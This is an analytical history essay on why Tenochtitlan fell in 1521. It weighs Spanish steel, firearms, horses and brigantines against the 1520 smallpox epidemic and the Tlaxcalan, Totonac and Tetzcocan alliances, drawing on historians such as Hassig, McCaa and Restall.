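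The historian Matthew Restall thinks the steel sword mattered more than guns or horses, according to *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education review of his work. A passage quoted on the blog Far Outliers (2012) claims only that steel let the Spaniards hold out until local allies could save them. That fits the fighting at Tlaxcala, where the Spaniards held their ground but could not win.

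### Crossbows, harquebuses and cannon

Spanish missile weapons were slow to load. A Tlaxcalan archer or slinger could shoot about six times a minute. A crossbow took about a minute to load and a harquebus a minute and a half. A falconet, which loaded from the breech, took half a minute. At those rates Cortés's whole force could fire about 50 shots a minute, roughly as many as eight or nine archers. The weapons were also heavy, and the men's arms became unsteady after half an hour.

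Spanish shots were valuable because they could pierce cotton armour at close range. A falconet ball flew straight for nearly 150 metres, compared with about 60 metres for a crossbow bolt. In local battles both sides normally advanced towards each other under a barrage of arrows and slingstones, but the Spaniards stood still, so the Tlaxcalans took twice as long to reach them and were under fire all the way. On the third day Cortés had half his men reload while the best marksmen fired, which kept the attackers too far away to use their own weapons well.

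Ammunition limited how long the Spaniards could keep using their guns and crossbows. HistoryNet estimates that an hour of hard fighting used up 180 to 320 kilograms of bolts, balls and powder, and that the expedition's porters could carry enough for only 7 to 12 hours. The estimate is rough because nobody recorded how much ammunition Cortés brought, but even 12 hours' worth would be little for a campaign against an empire.

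### Horses on open ground and in the city

*Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* (Daniel 1992) makes the best case for the horse, calling cavalry the "arm of decision" in the war. In Europe, disciplined infantry with pikes had already reduced horsemen to a supporting role, but Aztec soldiers had no such defence. They probably stood about two metres apart to swing their swords, and riders could charge through the gaps. At Cintla, on the Tabasco coast, 13 horsemen routed a huge force fighting the Spanish infantry.

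Otumba is Daniel's main example. Days after the flight from Tenochtitlan in 1520, an Aztec army surrounded the retreating Spaniards, who had lost all their cannon. The infantry closed ranks with the wounded in the middle and pinned the attackers in place, while horsemen in groups of five repeatedly rode through them. Cortés also told his infantry to aim for the Aztec leaders. This frightened the leaders' men and could also leave a unit without direction, because Aztec units followed the tall feather standards that leaders wore on their backs.

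Most of what we know about Otumba comes from Cortés and the soldier Bernal Díaz, who fought there and had reasons to make it sound heroic. However, Nahua informants also told the friar Bernardino de Sahagún of heavy Mexica losses.

Horses were much less useful inside the city. The Aztecs fought best in narrow places, and the Spaniards spent a great deal of time levelling houses and filling gaps in the causeways to give the horses room. Daniel still holds that fighting on open ground decided the war, since the Spaniards could not have begun the siege without winning there first. This seems too strong, because the Spaniards lost at three lakeside cities between January and April 1521 and besieged Tenochtitlan anyway. Otumba may have saved the expedition, but the cavalry still had to get past the lake and the causeways to reach the capital.

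### The brigantines on the lake

The brigantines could fight off the canoes that attacked both sides of the causeways, which swords and horses could not. Each was about 13 metres long and carried 12 oarsmen and a party of soldiers with crossbows and harquebuses, besides its cannon. The ships also stopped other canoes from bringing food and water into the city. Hassig thinks Cortés had little hope of cutting off Tenochtitlan without these ships.

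The brigantines could protect only the stretches of causeway they could reach, and the attackers had to cut openings in the causeways to let the ships through to the other side. The brigantines also did not control the lake alone. Cervera Obregón (2021) argues in *Historia Militar y la intervención armada mesoamericana en la guerra a Tenochtitlan* that Mexica canoe crews held up the assault until brigantines and allied canoes worked together against them.

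The Spanish designed the ships but depended on local materials and labour to build them. Workers cut and shaped the timbers in Tlaxcala and carried them to the Valley of Mexico, where others assembled the ships and dug a long canal to float them to the lake. The building site was well away from the shore to keep it safe from Aztec canoes. Another Spanish captain could have had the same idea, but he would have needed an ally willing to supply the timber and workers to carry it out.

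### Hassig's gunpowder test

In 2001, Hassig reasoned that firearms were probably not essential because the Spaniards attacked again after losing their cannon in June 1520, and took the city even though their powder ran out in the last weeks of the siege.

The lost cannon are weak evidence for his view, because the Spaniards replaced them. By the spring of 1521 newly arrived ships had fully restored their stocks of powder and weapons, and every brigantine carried a gun. The loss therefore mattered only in the months before the resupply, when the Spaniards fought at Otumba and attacked towns near Tlaxcala. They managed with few guns then, but escaping from the Aztecs and attacking smaller places during the farming season, when Tenochtitlan could do little to help, were both easier than storming the capital.

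The shortage of powder at the end is better evidence, but it came late. By then the attackers had closed the causeways and cut off supplies, and smallpox had been through the city. Winning the last weeks with little powder does not show that they could have fought along the causeways in June without it. Cortés also acted as if powder still mattered, since he let one of his men build a catapult as a substitute. The catapult didn't work, and the Spaniards abandoned it.

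Hassig's other evidence, however, suggests that guns were important. In the 2001 article he says that a few more days of fighting at Tlaxcala in 1519 would have used up the Spaniards' gunpowder and ensured their defeat. In 2016 he wrote that the Aztecs were still beating the allied armies inside Tenochtitlan at the end of the siege. To stop this, Spaniards with guns put on local dress and hid among the allied soldiers until the Aztecs attacked. He concluded that without such weapons, "Aztec armies remained superior".

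These claims are hard to reconcile unless firearms mattered more at some times than at others. They were probably essential at Tlaxcala in 1519, when 300 men with almost no help faced an army. They mattered less once the Spaniards had strong allies and a starving enemy. The test obscures this change because it covers the conquest as a whole.

We can also learn almost nothing from the test about steel, horses or ships. The Spaniards always had swords, so no episode shows how they would have fared without them. They always had horses too, including about 40 by the time they prepared to return to the valley. They came closest to fighting without cavalry in the causeway battles, where horses could do little and Cortés nearly lost everything.

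Two crossings of the causeways suggest that the brigantines mattered a good deal. In June 1520 the Spaniards had no brigantines to hold off the canoes, and they lost most of their force. A year later they had them and could fight their way in. The comparison isn't clean, because the first crossing was a retreat at night and the second was a planned assault with far more allies. Ocean-going ships had also brought the new guns, so Hassig's test removes one technology while relying on another.

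### The wider argument about technology

*Burying the White Gods* (2003), an article in the American Historical Review, makes the broadest case that technology was central to the conquest. It counts much more than weapons, including ships, navigation tools and printing presses. It also separates technical advantage from intelligence, since many historians fear that stressing technology will make them seem to rank peoples by intelligence.

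The article relies on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* to explain Spain's technological lead. Diamond argues that people in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East had protein-rich wild plants, such as wheat and peas, that made farming worthwhile early. Those crops then spread easily east and west across Eurasia. Mexican farmers first had to turn a wild grass with tiny seeds into maize, which took thousands of years. Eurasians therefore lived in dense, settled populations for longer, which gave them more time to develop metal tools, ships and guns.

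This explains why only one side had steel, but not why Tenochtitlan fell in 1521. The argument from ships is more useful for that. HistoryNet estimates that later landings multiplied the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold, though only about half survived the war. The Mexica had no sails and could not attack Cuba, so more Spaniards could come no matter how many the Mexica killed.

The historian Philip Hoffman argues that gunpowder mattered most. In a Caltech interview, *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, he points out that disease cannot explain the colonisation of India, where people had the same immunity as Europeans. That is a good argument for Asia, but it hardly applies to Mexico, where people had no such immunity.

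George Raudzens, who tested military superiority as a cause of the conquest in a 1995 article, is sceptical of it, as are Restall and J. C. Sharman. Dyck (2024) explains in a review essay, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, that Restall treats European superiority as one of the "myths" of the conquest. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, attacks the theory that wars within Europe produced guns, tactics and states that could then conquer the world. He argues that the features that defined this military revolution in Europe were missing from the expeditions overseas, and that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and deferring to strong local powers. According to a New York Journal of Books review of his later book, *Empires of the Weak*, he credits the conquistadors' success to alliances and disease.

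Sharman's argument works well against the idea that Cortés commanded a small version of a modern European army, since the expedition had only 15 harquebuses. It works less well against explanations based on swords and horses, which were old weapons and needed no military revolution. He disagrees most sharply with Daniel, who traces the Spaniards' close formations to their recent wars in Italy. Restall describes the conquistadors as civilians without military training, and Cervera Obregón also doubts their training. But Díaz recalled that they did not dare break ranks, because anyone who did was quickly wounded. Untrained men could have learned to stay in formation in a few days at Tlaxcala, so the tactics may have worked even if nobody had brought them from Italy.

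The sceptics' strongest evidence is that Spaniards with the same kinds of weapons failed in their early attempts on Yucatán and elsewhere, so weapons alone were clearly not enough. A second HistoryNet article cites Cortés's equal success against Europeans with the same technology as a sign of leadership. However, his main European opponent was Narváez, whose men he had largely bribed.

Cervera Obregón goes furthest in playing down Spanish weapons. He writes that most of the weapons in the war, and most of the men who used them, were Mesoamerican. He finds it pointless to compare one Spaniard with a sword to one Mexica with a macuahuitl, since the battles were not duels. He prefers to call the war a Mesoamerican armed intervention rather than a Spanish conquest. The count of weapons shows who did most of the fighting, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the rarer Spanish ones.

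### Breaking a line and exploiting the gap

Hassig explains how one per cent of an army could matter so much. In central Mexico, both sides normally had the same weapons and formed a broad front. As long as the front held, each soldier had to watch only the enemy before him. An army that broke through could send men through the gap to attack the rest of the line from the side and rear, but equal weapons made this very hard. So the larger army usually won by extending its front past the end of the enemy's.

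Spanish crossbows and guns could open a gap in an enemy line from a distance. At Tlaxcala the Spaniards could use this only to defend themselves, because a few hundred men who ran into a gap would soon have been surrounded. The Tlaxcalans had plenty of men but no reliable way to break an Aztec line. Once the two were allied, the Spaniards could open gaps and the Tlaxcalans had enough men to attack through them.

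Suppose an army wins a battle only if it opens a gap and then exploits it. In this example, with invented numbers, its chance of opening a gap is 80% with Spanish weapons and 10% without them. Its chance of then exploiting the gap is 80% if it has a large allied force and 5% if the army is small. Multiplying the two chances gives its chance of winning.

| | Small force | Large allied force |
|---|---|---|
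| Without Spanish weapons | 0.5% | 8% |
| With Spanish weapons | 4% | 64% |

Without the weapons, the large army's chance of winning falls from 64% to 8%, a loss of about 88% of its original chance. Without the allies, it falls to 4%, a loss of about 94%. These shares add up to more than 180% because the same victories needed both the weapons and the allies, so both calculations count them.

The answer also depends on the order in which we add the causes. Weapons add only 3.5 points to the small force but 56 to the large one. A historian who starts with the Spaniards and then adds the allies will give the allies nearly all the credit, while one who starts with the allies will give it to the weapons. Averaging the two results would divide the credit, but it would not show what happens when either cause is missing.

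In this example, Spanish weapons make victory eight times as likely for either force, but that figure too depends on the comparison. If the Tlaxcalans had found another way to open gaps half the time, the same weapons would have raised their chances by only 60%. A weapon's value also depends on how the enemy responds to it.

### How the Aztecs adapted

Opponents began adapting within days. The Tlaxcalans lured the Spaniards into ambushes and then attacked at night. Night attacks were unusual in Mexico because commanders signalled with standards, which nobody could see in the dark. But darkness took away the Spaniards' advantage in range, and the Tlaxcalans knew where their targets were. The attack failed partly because Spanish horsemen broke one side of it.

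The Mexica later harassed the Spanish camps at night to keep the men from resting. At Ixtapalapa in early 1521, defenders broke the dikes and flooded the city while the Spaniards were inside. When Cortés moved to cut Tenochtitlan's water supply, he found warriors already waiting at the pipes. The Mexica also dug pits against horses and opened gaps in the causeways. According to Díaz, they drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the brigantines and made long lances from captured Spanish swords.

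The Aztecs could counter either horses or guns, but countering one made them more vulnerable to the other. At Xochimilco a mass of Aztec soldiers with improvised pikes stopped a cavalry charge at a bridge and dragged Cortés from his horse. Spanish infantry and local allies rescued him. The tactic was close to the European defence against cavalry, but the Aztecs never used it widely. Daniel, drawing on Hassig's earlier work, gives two reasons. Professional warriors would have needed a long time to retrain, and men packed closely enough to stop horses would have been an easier target for guns.

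Most of the other defences worked only if the Spaniards came to them. Pits and broken causeways protected a city well but could not drive an enemy out of the valley. The Spaniards adapted too, by filling the gaps and pulling down houses. Cortés also disguised gunners and hid them among his allies to draw an attack, which suggests that the Mexica had learned to be wary of Spanish troops.

The Spanish technical advantage was therefore shrinking in the streets and on the causeways, where the Mexica had learned most, but not everywhere. Cortés had more horses and men in 1521 than in 1519, as well as a fleet on the lake. The Mexica could use captured swords, but they had no equivalent of the ships that brought the Spanish new weapons. More time might have changed that, since Dyck notes that Inca forces in Peru later captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. But the Mexica had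 less than eleven months between driving Cortés out and facing the siege, and there was an epidemic during part of that time.

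## Did smallpox decide the war?

Disease is the main alternative to weapons as an explanation of the conquest. David S. Jones's *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003) quotes the historian Karen Kupperman, who held that European diseases, not superior technology, "defeated the Indians in the early years". Disease can explain only part of the conquest of Mexico, because Cortés had entered the Aztec capital, seized its ruler and fled before smallpox reached the city.

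### The epidemic and the campaign

According to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*, smallpox broke out in December 1518 among enslaved Africans in the mines of Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic). By May 1519 it had killed a third of the remaining native people there, and it then spread to Cuba and Puerto Rico. Cortés had left Cuba in February 1519 and seems to have just missed it.

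Narváez's fleet carried smallpox to Mexico in 1520. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with the fleet, reported that August that Cuban Indians on board had infected people on the island of Cozumel and then on the mainland coast. Many later chroniclers blame an African slave instead. McCaa traces the route inland from the coast in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995).

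| Date | The war | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 1520 | Narváez lands; Cortés defeats him | Reaches the Gulf coast |
| 30 June 1520 | The Spaniards flee Tenochtitlan | Spreading slowly inland |
| July–September 1520 | The Spaniards recover in Tlaxcala and attack nearby towns | Reaches Tlaxcala, about 150 miles inland |
| September–December 1520 | Cortés prepares to return | Strikes Tenochtitlan for about 60 days; Cuitlahua dies |
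| 28 December 1520 | Cortés sets out for the Valley of Mexico | Has eased in the capital and moved towards Chalco |
| 22 May 1521 | The assault on Tenochtitlan begins | Over in the capital for about five months |

Smallpox came too late to explain the alliance with Tlaxcala in 1519. The Mexica could still fight despite the disease, and they won several battles in 1521. Smallpox could still have decided the siege, but whether it did depends partly on how many people it killed.

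### How many people died in 1520?

Nobody counted the dead. Hassig writes that smallpox killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year, but he cites chronicles for this figure, not a calculation. In 1993 Francis Brooks argued that the toll was far smaller. McCaa quotes him as calling the outbreak "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe".

Brooks compared the accounts of Cortés, his secretary López de Gómara, the soldier Bernal Díaz, and the friars Motolinía and Sahagún. He concluded that later writers had copied the stories of mass death from Motolinía's *Historia*, which likened Mexico's sufferings to the ten plagues of Egypt. If Brooks was right, several accounts that seem independent rely on Motolinía, who had a religious reason to exaggerate.

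McCaa reread the five sources and added every other published one in Spanish or Nahuatl that seemed relevant. Some were written before Motolinía reached Mexico in 1524, so they could not have copied him. Vázquez de Ayllón wrote in 1520 that smallpox had done great harm on the coast. Cortés wrote in May 1522 that many chieftains had died of it, and he compared the outbreak with those on the Caribbean islands, where the native population had almost disappeared.

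The *Historia* is also a poor guide to what Motolinía thought. The Mexican scholar Edmundo O'Gorman showed that somebody else, probably in Spain, had carelessly abridged it from a longer work, the *Memoriales*. Motolinía wrote in the *Memoriales* that half the people died in some provinces and slightly fewer in others. The *Historia* changed this to more than half in most provinces. It also left out a passage in which Motolinía stressed how much Mexico's plagues differed from Egypt's.

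The native annals are McCaa's best evidence. They normally recorded only the main events of a year. For the century before the Spaniards came, the annals of Cuauhtitlan mention just two epidemics, both lasting several years. Several annals list smallpox as the event of 1520. Those of Tecamachalco, a town well east of the Valley, record "great smallpox" for that year and do not mention the conquest. The Nahua elders who described the epidemic for Sahagún remembered mild cases, in which the pustules were far apart and few people died, but they said repeatedly that a great many others had died.

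This is enough to rule out a mild outbreak, but not to fix a percentage. McCaa thinks the share of people who died lies between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the middle, at about 30%. The conquistador Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia put it at more than a quarter. He was claiming a reward for his part in the siege, so he had little reason to credit disease with weakening the enemy. Hassig's 40% is possible but towards the high end.

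Death tolls in millions are even less certain. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the toll of this epidemic at 5 to 8 million. But estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 run from 4.5 million to 30 million. The best-known high figure, 25.2 million, comes from Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, who inferred it from tribute records using a long chain of assumptions. If that figure is right, 5 to 8 million deaths would be 20% to 32% of the population, close to McCaa's estimate. The lowest population estimate is smaller than even the low end of that death toll, so the two can't both be right.

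Genetic work published in July 2026 bears on Brooks's comparison with Europe. Researchers recovered the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) calls them the strongest direct evidence so far that colonisation brought the disease. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that the researchers tested 13 people from a cemetery in northern Chile and found the virus in two. Its lineage had split from European strains around 1296 and falls between Viking-age and modern strains.

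Smallpox lost working genes over the centuries, which may have made it deadlier to humans (The New York Times, 2026). The strains that the Spaniards carried may therefore have been fairly mild in Europe, as Brooks assumed, but they were not necessarily mild in Mexico. Shigeki Nakagome, one of the researchers, points out that a virus that was milder to Europeans could still do great damage among people who had never been exposed to it. The Chilean bones don't show how deadly smallpox was in Mexico. They date from some time between the late 1400s and the early 1600s, and two infections are too few to estimate a death rate. Nakagome adds that nobody yet knows which strain arrived on each occasion.

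### What the epidemic did to the defence

Most simply, smallpox left fewer defenders. Sahagún wrote that many veteran soldiers died, and others were too ill to fight for a time. According to Díaz, the Spaniards entered Tetzcoco unopposed around the New Year partly because many of its warriors were still weak. Most survivors would have recovered by the time the siege began in May, so the lasting reduction in defenders came from the deaths.

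Motolinía says that smallpox killed mainly the poor and the children, while the siege killed the lords. The annals name many rulers among the epidemic's dead. These accounts can both be true, because commoners far outnumbered lords, and an epidemic that struck everyone equally would still have killed mostly commoners. In 1520 rulers died in several cities within months of one another. Their deaths could matter out of proportion to their number, since the death of a ruler had often set off a revolt against the Aztecs.

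Smallpox probably killed the most important of them, Cuitlahua, as McCaa argues. Brooks denied this. He put the death at the end of August or September, probably too early for an epidemic that Hassig dates to mid-October in the Valley. He seems to have counted Cuitlahua's 80-day reign from Moctezuma's death in June. But the Annals of Tenochtitlan record that Cuitlahua died "of the pustules" at the end of the month of Quecholli, in late November or early December, which would put the start of his reign in mid-September. Peter Martyr, a chronicler in Spain who died in 1526, also named smallpox as the cause. One painted Nahua record shows small globes around the king's shrouded body, and the nineteenth-century historian Manuel Orozco y Berra read these as the sign for the disease.

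It is harder to say what Cuitlahua would have done if he had lived. He had driven the Spaniards out and was trying to rally other states against them. But Cortés set out only about four weeks after his death, so Cuitlahua would have had little time for a campaign, and many of his soldiers would have been sick. His successor, Cuauhtemoc, held the city through almost three months of siege, so the Mexica did not lack a determined commander. Cuitlahua's death probably hurt them more outside the capital, where Cuauhtemoc had no time to win back wavering towns before the Spaniards returned. Cortés took those towns one at a time, often by diplomacy. McCaa quotes a military history that calls the victory "more political than military".

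The deaths also gave Cortés a role in choosing native rulers. In his 1522 letter, he claimed that chieftains were dying and that their people wanted him to choose the successors. He had a motive for saying this, because he needed to justify appointing native rulers without royal authority. But Díaz also describes him choosing successors in Tlaxcala, and Díaz did not simply repeat what Cortés said. Virginia Tech's *Demographic Catastrophe* notes that Díaz wrote in the 1560s to correct a very flattering biography of his commander.

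Hunger followed the disease. Sahagún's informants remembered that many people starved because nobody was well enough to look after them, and Motolinía wrote that nobody was left to make bread. The epidemic also struck the Valley before the farming season ended, so it probably damaged the harvest that the city needed for the coming year, although the sources give no figures for the loss.

An epidemic among the Hopi of the American Southwest in 1898–99 suggests how much nursing could matter. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, or about 6%. In a settlement half the size that refused care, 163 died, or 74%. The groups chose whether to accept care, so they may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. In Tenochtitlan, adults and children fell ill together, and nobody in the city had nursed smallpox before.

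### The allies died too

Smallpox reached Tlaxcala before it reached Tenochtitlan, and it killed Maxixcatzin, one of the confederacy's rulers and Cortés's most useful ally there. Maxixcatzin had taken in the beaten Spaniards in July 1520. When the Mexica tried to win over the Tlaxcalans that summer, he had persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. Nobody recorded the date of his death.

If smallpox killed the same share of people on both sides, it did not change the ratio between their armies. As a hypothetical example, if an epidemic killed 30% of 100,000 native allies and 30% of 100,000 defenders, each side would have 70,000 left. Most Spaniards were safe because they had caught smallpox as children. One Spanish writer of the time thought it remarkable that a man he knew had not caught it until after his twentieth year. But the Spaniards were so few that their survival hardly changed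 the numbers. Their survival mattered more politically, because Cortés stayed alive while native rulers on both sides were dying.

The losses probably still hurt the Mexica more. Tlaxcala lost Maxixcatzin, one of its four rulers, only after its loyalty was secure, whereas the Mexica lost their king just before an invasion. As towns around the lakes changed sides, the attackers could replace their dead, while the Mexica had fewer places to recruit from.

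Hassig's method of removing one cause at a time works fairly well here, because a very small change, such as the infected passengers missing Narváez's fleet, would have kept smallpox out in 1520. If the epidemic killed 30% of the city, Tenochtitlan would have begun 1521 with about 43% more people without it. Hassig thinks a few more weeks might have turned the siege against the Spaniards, so the extra defenders could have been enough. However, Tlaxcala would have been stronger too, and a blockaded city with more people would have run out of food sooner.

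The change might also have only delayed the epidemic. Ships from the infected islands kept landing men and supplies in Mexico during the winter and spring, and any of them might have brought the virus. Smallpox probably made the fall of Tenochtitlan in 1521 more likely, but the evidence isn't good enough to say that the city would have held out without it.

### The argument over "virgin soil"

In 1976, the historian Alfred Crosby gave the usual explanation for the death toll. He defined virgin-soil epidemics as those that strike people who have had no contact with a disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". Jared Diamond later wrote in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* that Native Americans had "neither immune nor genetic resistance" to the main Old World germs.

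Jones objects that the phrase "no immunity" confuses several different things. People who survive an infection keep antibodies and other defences against it, but they do not pass these on to their descendants, apart from some brief protection that mothers give to infants. A population can also become genetically resistant to a disease if enough people without the protective genes have died of it. And hunger, exhaustion or stress can weaken anyone. Crosby himself played down genetic weakness and emphasised conditions such as malnutrition and social chaos, though many writers who cite him leave this out.

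There is little evidence for a genetic weakness. In 1968 the geneticist James Neel studied the first measles outbreak among isolated Yanomami communities in Venezuela and Brazil. Many people died, but he found no sign that the Yanomami were innately more susceptible. The virologist Francis Black proposed that Native Americans were vulnerable because they are unusually alike in the relevant genes, and a virus that has multiplied in one person is better adapted to others with similar genes. His best evidence is that measles caught from a relative tends to be worse than measles caught from a stranger.

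*Genome-Wide Selection Scans in Mexican Indigenous Populations* reports possible signs of natural selection in immune genes among people in northern Mexico today. If later work confirms this, it would suggest that epidemics favoured some people's genes over others', but it would not show that Native Americans in 1520 lacked a protection that Europeans had.

Jones concludes that it is probably impossible to know what share of the deaths was due to lack of prior exposure, and that each population's fate depended on its social and physical conditions. He thinks the "no immunity" explanation appeals to people because it makes the deaths look inevitable and therefore nobody's fault.

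His argument works better for the century after the conquest than for 1520. No Spaniard was governing Tenochtitlan or forcing its people to work when smallpox arrived. The city had just fought a war in its own streets, which may have made things worse, but the most obvious difference from a Spanish city is that its adults had never had the disease. That alone could have made the toll much higher, without any genetic weakness. McCaa reasons that if only children were at risk in Europe, and they made up a third of the population, an equally deadly strain would kill at least three times as large a share of a population where everyone was at risk. The lack of nursing would raise the toll further.

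### The epidemics after the conquest

Mexico's population fell over about a century, by as much as 95% on some estimates, though people often attribute the collapse to the epidemic that struck during the war. Jones points out that a fall on that scale could come from a small yearly excess of deaths over births. A population that shrinks by 3% a year loses about 95% of its people in 100 years.

Spanish rule made recovery harder. Forced labour and heavy tribute left people with less food and less time to grow it. Hunger made the survivors of one disease more vulnerable to the next, and fewer children were born. Francisco Ceynos, a royal judge who had lived in Mexico for more than thirty years, wrote in 1565 that excessive taxes and mistreatment had reduced the population as much as illness had. War and displacement had similar effects elsewhere in the Americas.

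The later epidemics varied in severity. When measles came in 1531, the friars had some warning and told people to avoid bathing, and Motolinía thought fewer people died than in 1520. The epidemic of 1545, which the Nahuas called *cocoliztli*, or "pestilence", was far worse. Sahagún claimed to have buried 10,000 people in Tlatelolco, which shared an island with Tenochtitlan, before he fell ill himself. Another great epidemic began in 1576. Sahagún considered the 1545 epidemic the deadliest, while Juan Bautista Pomar, the historian of Tetzcoco, chose that of 1520. McCaa thinks the 1520 epidemic probably had a lower death rate than those of 1545 and 1576, but may have killed more people because the population was larger then.

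Nobody is sure what caused the epidemics of 1545 and 1576. Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that the two epidemics killed 7 to 17 million people, and suspect a native haemorrhagic fever that rodents spread during severe droughts. Tree rings show when the droughts occurred. In 2018 Vågene and colleagues published evidence for another possible cause. *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA* explains that the team recovered *Salmonella enterica* from teeth in a cemetery that documents link to the epidemic of 1545–1550. The strain was Paratyphi C, which causes enteric fever, a severe illness similar to typhoid.

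This bacterium probably came from Europe. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* cites a Norwegian skeleton that shows Paratyphi C was in Europe about 800 years ago. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* adds a case from the Spanish army. But finding the bacterium in some victims doesn't prove it caused the whole epidemic. The rodent-borne viruses behind such fevers carry their genes as RNA, so a search for DNA would have missed them. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, which appeared three years later, still describes the cause of the deadliest epidemics as unknown.

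If the haemorrhagic-fever theory is right, two of the century's worst epidemics came from a local disease and were not virgin-soil epidemics. Drought and that disease might have killed many people even under Aztec rule, though colonial hardship could have raised the death toll.

### Immunity, timing and luck

The Spaniards' resistance to smallpox was a structural advantage. They had acquired it through childhood infections, which were common across Spain, so other Spanish captains would have had it too. But the advantage was greatest the first time the disease struck, in 1520, because survivors were normally immune afterwards. A later expedition would have faced a less vulnerable population.

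Smallpox arrived when it did by luck. The disease would probably have reached Mexico before long anyway, but nobody could have counted on it killing the Mexica ruler just before the Spaniards returned.

Smallpox could have worked against the Spaniards if it had arrived earlier. If Cortés's own ships had carried it in 1519, it might have spread through Tlaxcala before he had an alliance there. The Tlaxcalans could then have been too weak to help him, or could have blamed him for the deaths. Even in 1520, a difference of about two months could have mattered. Smallpox took about four months to travel from the coast to Tlaxcala. If it had taken two, it would have arrived in July, along with the wounded survivors of the flight from Tenochtitlan, and might have killed Maxixcatzin before he could speak for them.

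## Why did local states fight beside the Spaniards, and who led the coalition?

Maxixcatzin's support was vital in July 1520 because the Spaniards could not have recovered without Tlaxcala. By the following summer they belonged to a much larger coalition, in which only about one soldier in a hundred was Spanish. Historians disagree about whether Cortés led this coalition or its members used him to fight their own war. If local rulers were already looking for help against the Aztecs, Cortés needed less luck to find allies.

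### The other 99 per cent

The historian Federico Navarrete (2021) puts the besieging army at more than 100,000 fighters, of whom barely 1,000 were Spaniards. He thinks the Mexica and their few remaining allies raised about 50,000. Hassig's figures for the three columns at the causeways add up to about 600 Spaniards and 60,000 to 75,000 allies. Spaniards made up about 1% of the force in both estimates.

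Most of the attackers were Nahuas who had recently been Aztec subjects, as Matthew Restall points out in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Some came from Tetzcoco, one of the three cities that had led the empire, so the siege was partly a civil war among the Aztecs.

The allies supplied much more than soldiers. Carballo's *Native conquistadors* (2021) lists food, a safe place to retreat to, and knowledge of the land and of local ways of fighting. Navarrete counts tens of thousands of women, cooks, servants and porters besides the fighters. According to Dyck, the historian Stefan Rinke also describes Indigenous people and enslaved Africans and Caribbean islanders who spied, scouted, dug canals and built huts for the expedition. The allies also provided the timber for the brigantines and the base at Tetzcoco.

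Navarrete doubts Cortés's claim that he commanded the allies, because the Spaniards depended on them to stay alive. The doubt is reasonable, but dependence alone doesn't settle who was in charge, since many commanders have relied on others for food and transport and still given the orders. We also need to know why the allies joined and what they did when they disagreed with Cortés.

### Why the Totonacs, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco joined

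The Totonacs of the Gulf coast joined first. They paid tribute to the Aztecs, and Cortés promised to help them. *¿Quién conquistó México?* (2024) describes the empire as resting solely on violence and on the tribute, labour and military service it took from its subjects, who preferred to risk siding with a newcomer. "Solely" is too strong, since Smith's excavations in Morelos suggest that Aztec rule there was bearable. But even a ruler who found it bearable might want to stop paying tribute if he thought somebody could protect him from the consequences.

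The Totonac commoners may have been less keen on the alliance than their rulers. When Cortés destroyed the statues of the gods at Cempoala, a Totonac town allied with him, the commoners revolted. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, takes this as a sign of a wide gap between the town's rulers and its people. He also notes that the alliance limited Cortés's options. If Cortés had retreated from Tlaxcala in September 1519, the Totonacs would have seen that he could not protect them and might have turned against him.

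Tlaxcala was losing its long war with the Aztecs. In the El País interview *Isabel Bueno*, the historian explains that Tlaxcala could not get basic goods such as cotton and salt or use its own trade routes. Its main ally, Huexotzinco, had gone over to the Aztecs in 1512 and returned only in 1517, and Cholula had left Tlaxcala for the Aztecs a year or two before Cortés arrived.

Bueno says the ruler of Cempoala suggested the alliance with Tlaxcala to Cortés. Yet the Tlaxcalans fought him for three weeks before accepting him, a delay Hassig attributes to their internal politics. Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king, but two provinces held most of the power. Maxixcatzin ruled Ocotelolco, which had the main market, and Xicotencatl the Elder ruled Tizatlan, which controlled the army. Because Xicotencatl the Elder was blind and infirm, his son, Xicotencatl the Younger,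 commanded the troops and did most of the ruling.

A quick victory over the Spaniards would have made the younger Xicotencatl the leading man in Tlaxcala, which gave Maxixcatzin a reason to want peace. As Tlaxcalan losses grew, the other rulers came to agree with Maxixcatzin. They ordered Xicotencatl four times to stop fighting. He gave in only after Ocotelolco's commander, Chichimecateuctli, had withdrawn his troops, and the soldiers from Huexotzinco had left too.

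Hassig thinks the rivalry was so strong that whatever position one leader took on the Spaniards, the other would almost certainly have taken the opposite one. This claim is hard to test, and it largely discounts the possibility that anyone judged the Spaniards on their merits. *La confrontación tlaxcalteca* discusses an account in which a Tlaxcalan warrior distrusted the envoys from Cempoala and suspected that the offers of friendship hid a plan to subjugate his people. If the account is accurate, at least one opponent of the alliance saw the danger from the start.

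The Tlaxcalans sealed the alliance with marriages, as local rulers usually did. Xicotencatl the Elder gave a daughter to Cortés, who passed her on to Pedro de Alvarado, and Maxixcatzin gave one to another captain, Juan Velázquez de León. Other nobles gave the Spaniards more than 300 of their daughters. These marriages tied both factions to the Spaniards, whatever they had argued earlier.

Tetzcoco joined because Ixtlilxochitl and the king, Coanacoch, were in dispute over its throne. Ixtlilxochitl took the Spanish side, and Coanacoch fled to Tenochtitlan. Hassig suggests that without Spanish support Ixtlilxochitl's faction might have lost the city, because Coanacoch still had loyal troops in Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards needed Ixtlilxochitl just as much, since he gave them soldiers and supplies within reach of the capital and made them less dependent on Tlaxcala.

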